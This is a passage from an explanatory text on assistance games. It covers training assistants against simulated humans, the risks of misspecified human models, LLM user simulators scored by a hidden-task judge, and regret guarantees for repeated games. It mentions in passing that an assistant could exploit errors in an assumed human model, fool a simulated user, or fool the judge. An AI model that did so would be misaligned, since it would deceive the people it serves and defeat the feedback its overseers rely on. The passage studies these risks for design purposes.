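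Training also restores the reward channel. If a program simulates the person, that person is part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes θ. The simulator knows the goal, so a normal step() could return the true reward, and AssistanceZero learns from both the goal and the reward. The reward disappears only when the assistant works with a real person, and by then the assistant has learned to act without it.

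This works only to the extent that the simulated person behaves like the real one. In the wall example, the assistant's conclusion depended on assumed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 for how people behave. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about methods that infer a hidden reward. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from data alone how that reward relates to people's behaviour, and it may exploit any error in the assumed relationship. For example, an assistant that assumes silent users are satisfied could mistake a confused user for a happy one.

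For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose letting one model play the user while another uses a hidden task description to judge whether the assistant succeeded. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward. This removes one reason to deceive the user, but the secure feedback assumption now requires that the assistant not fool the judge.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person knows her current preference and acts on it, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Here too, the assistant observes the true reward after each round. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. In this setting, the paper's algorithms guarantee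 that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also prove that there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.
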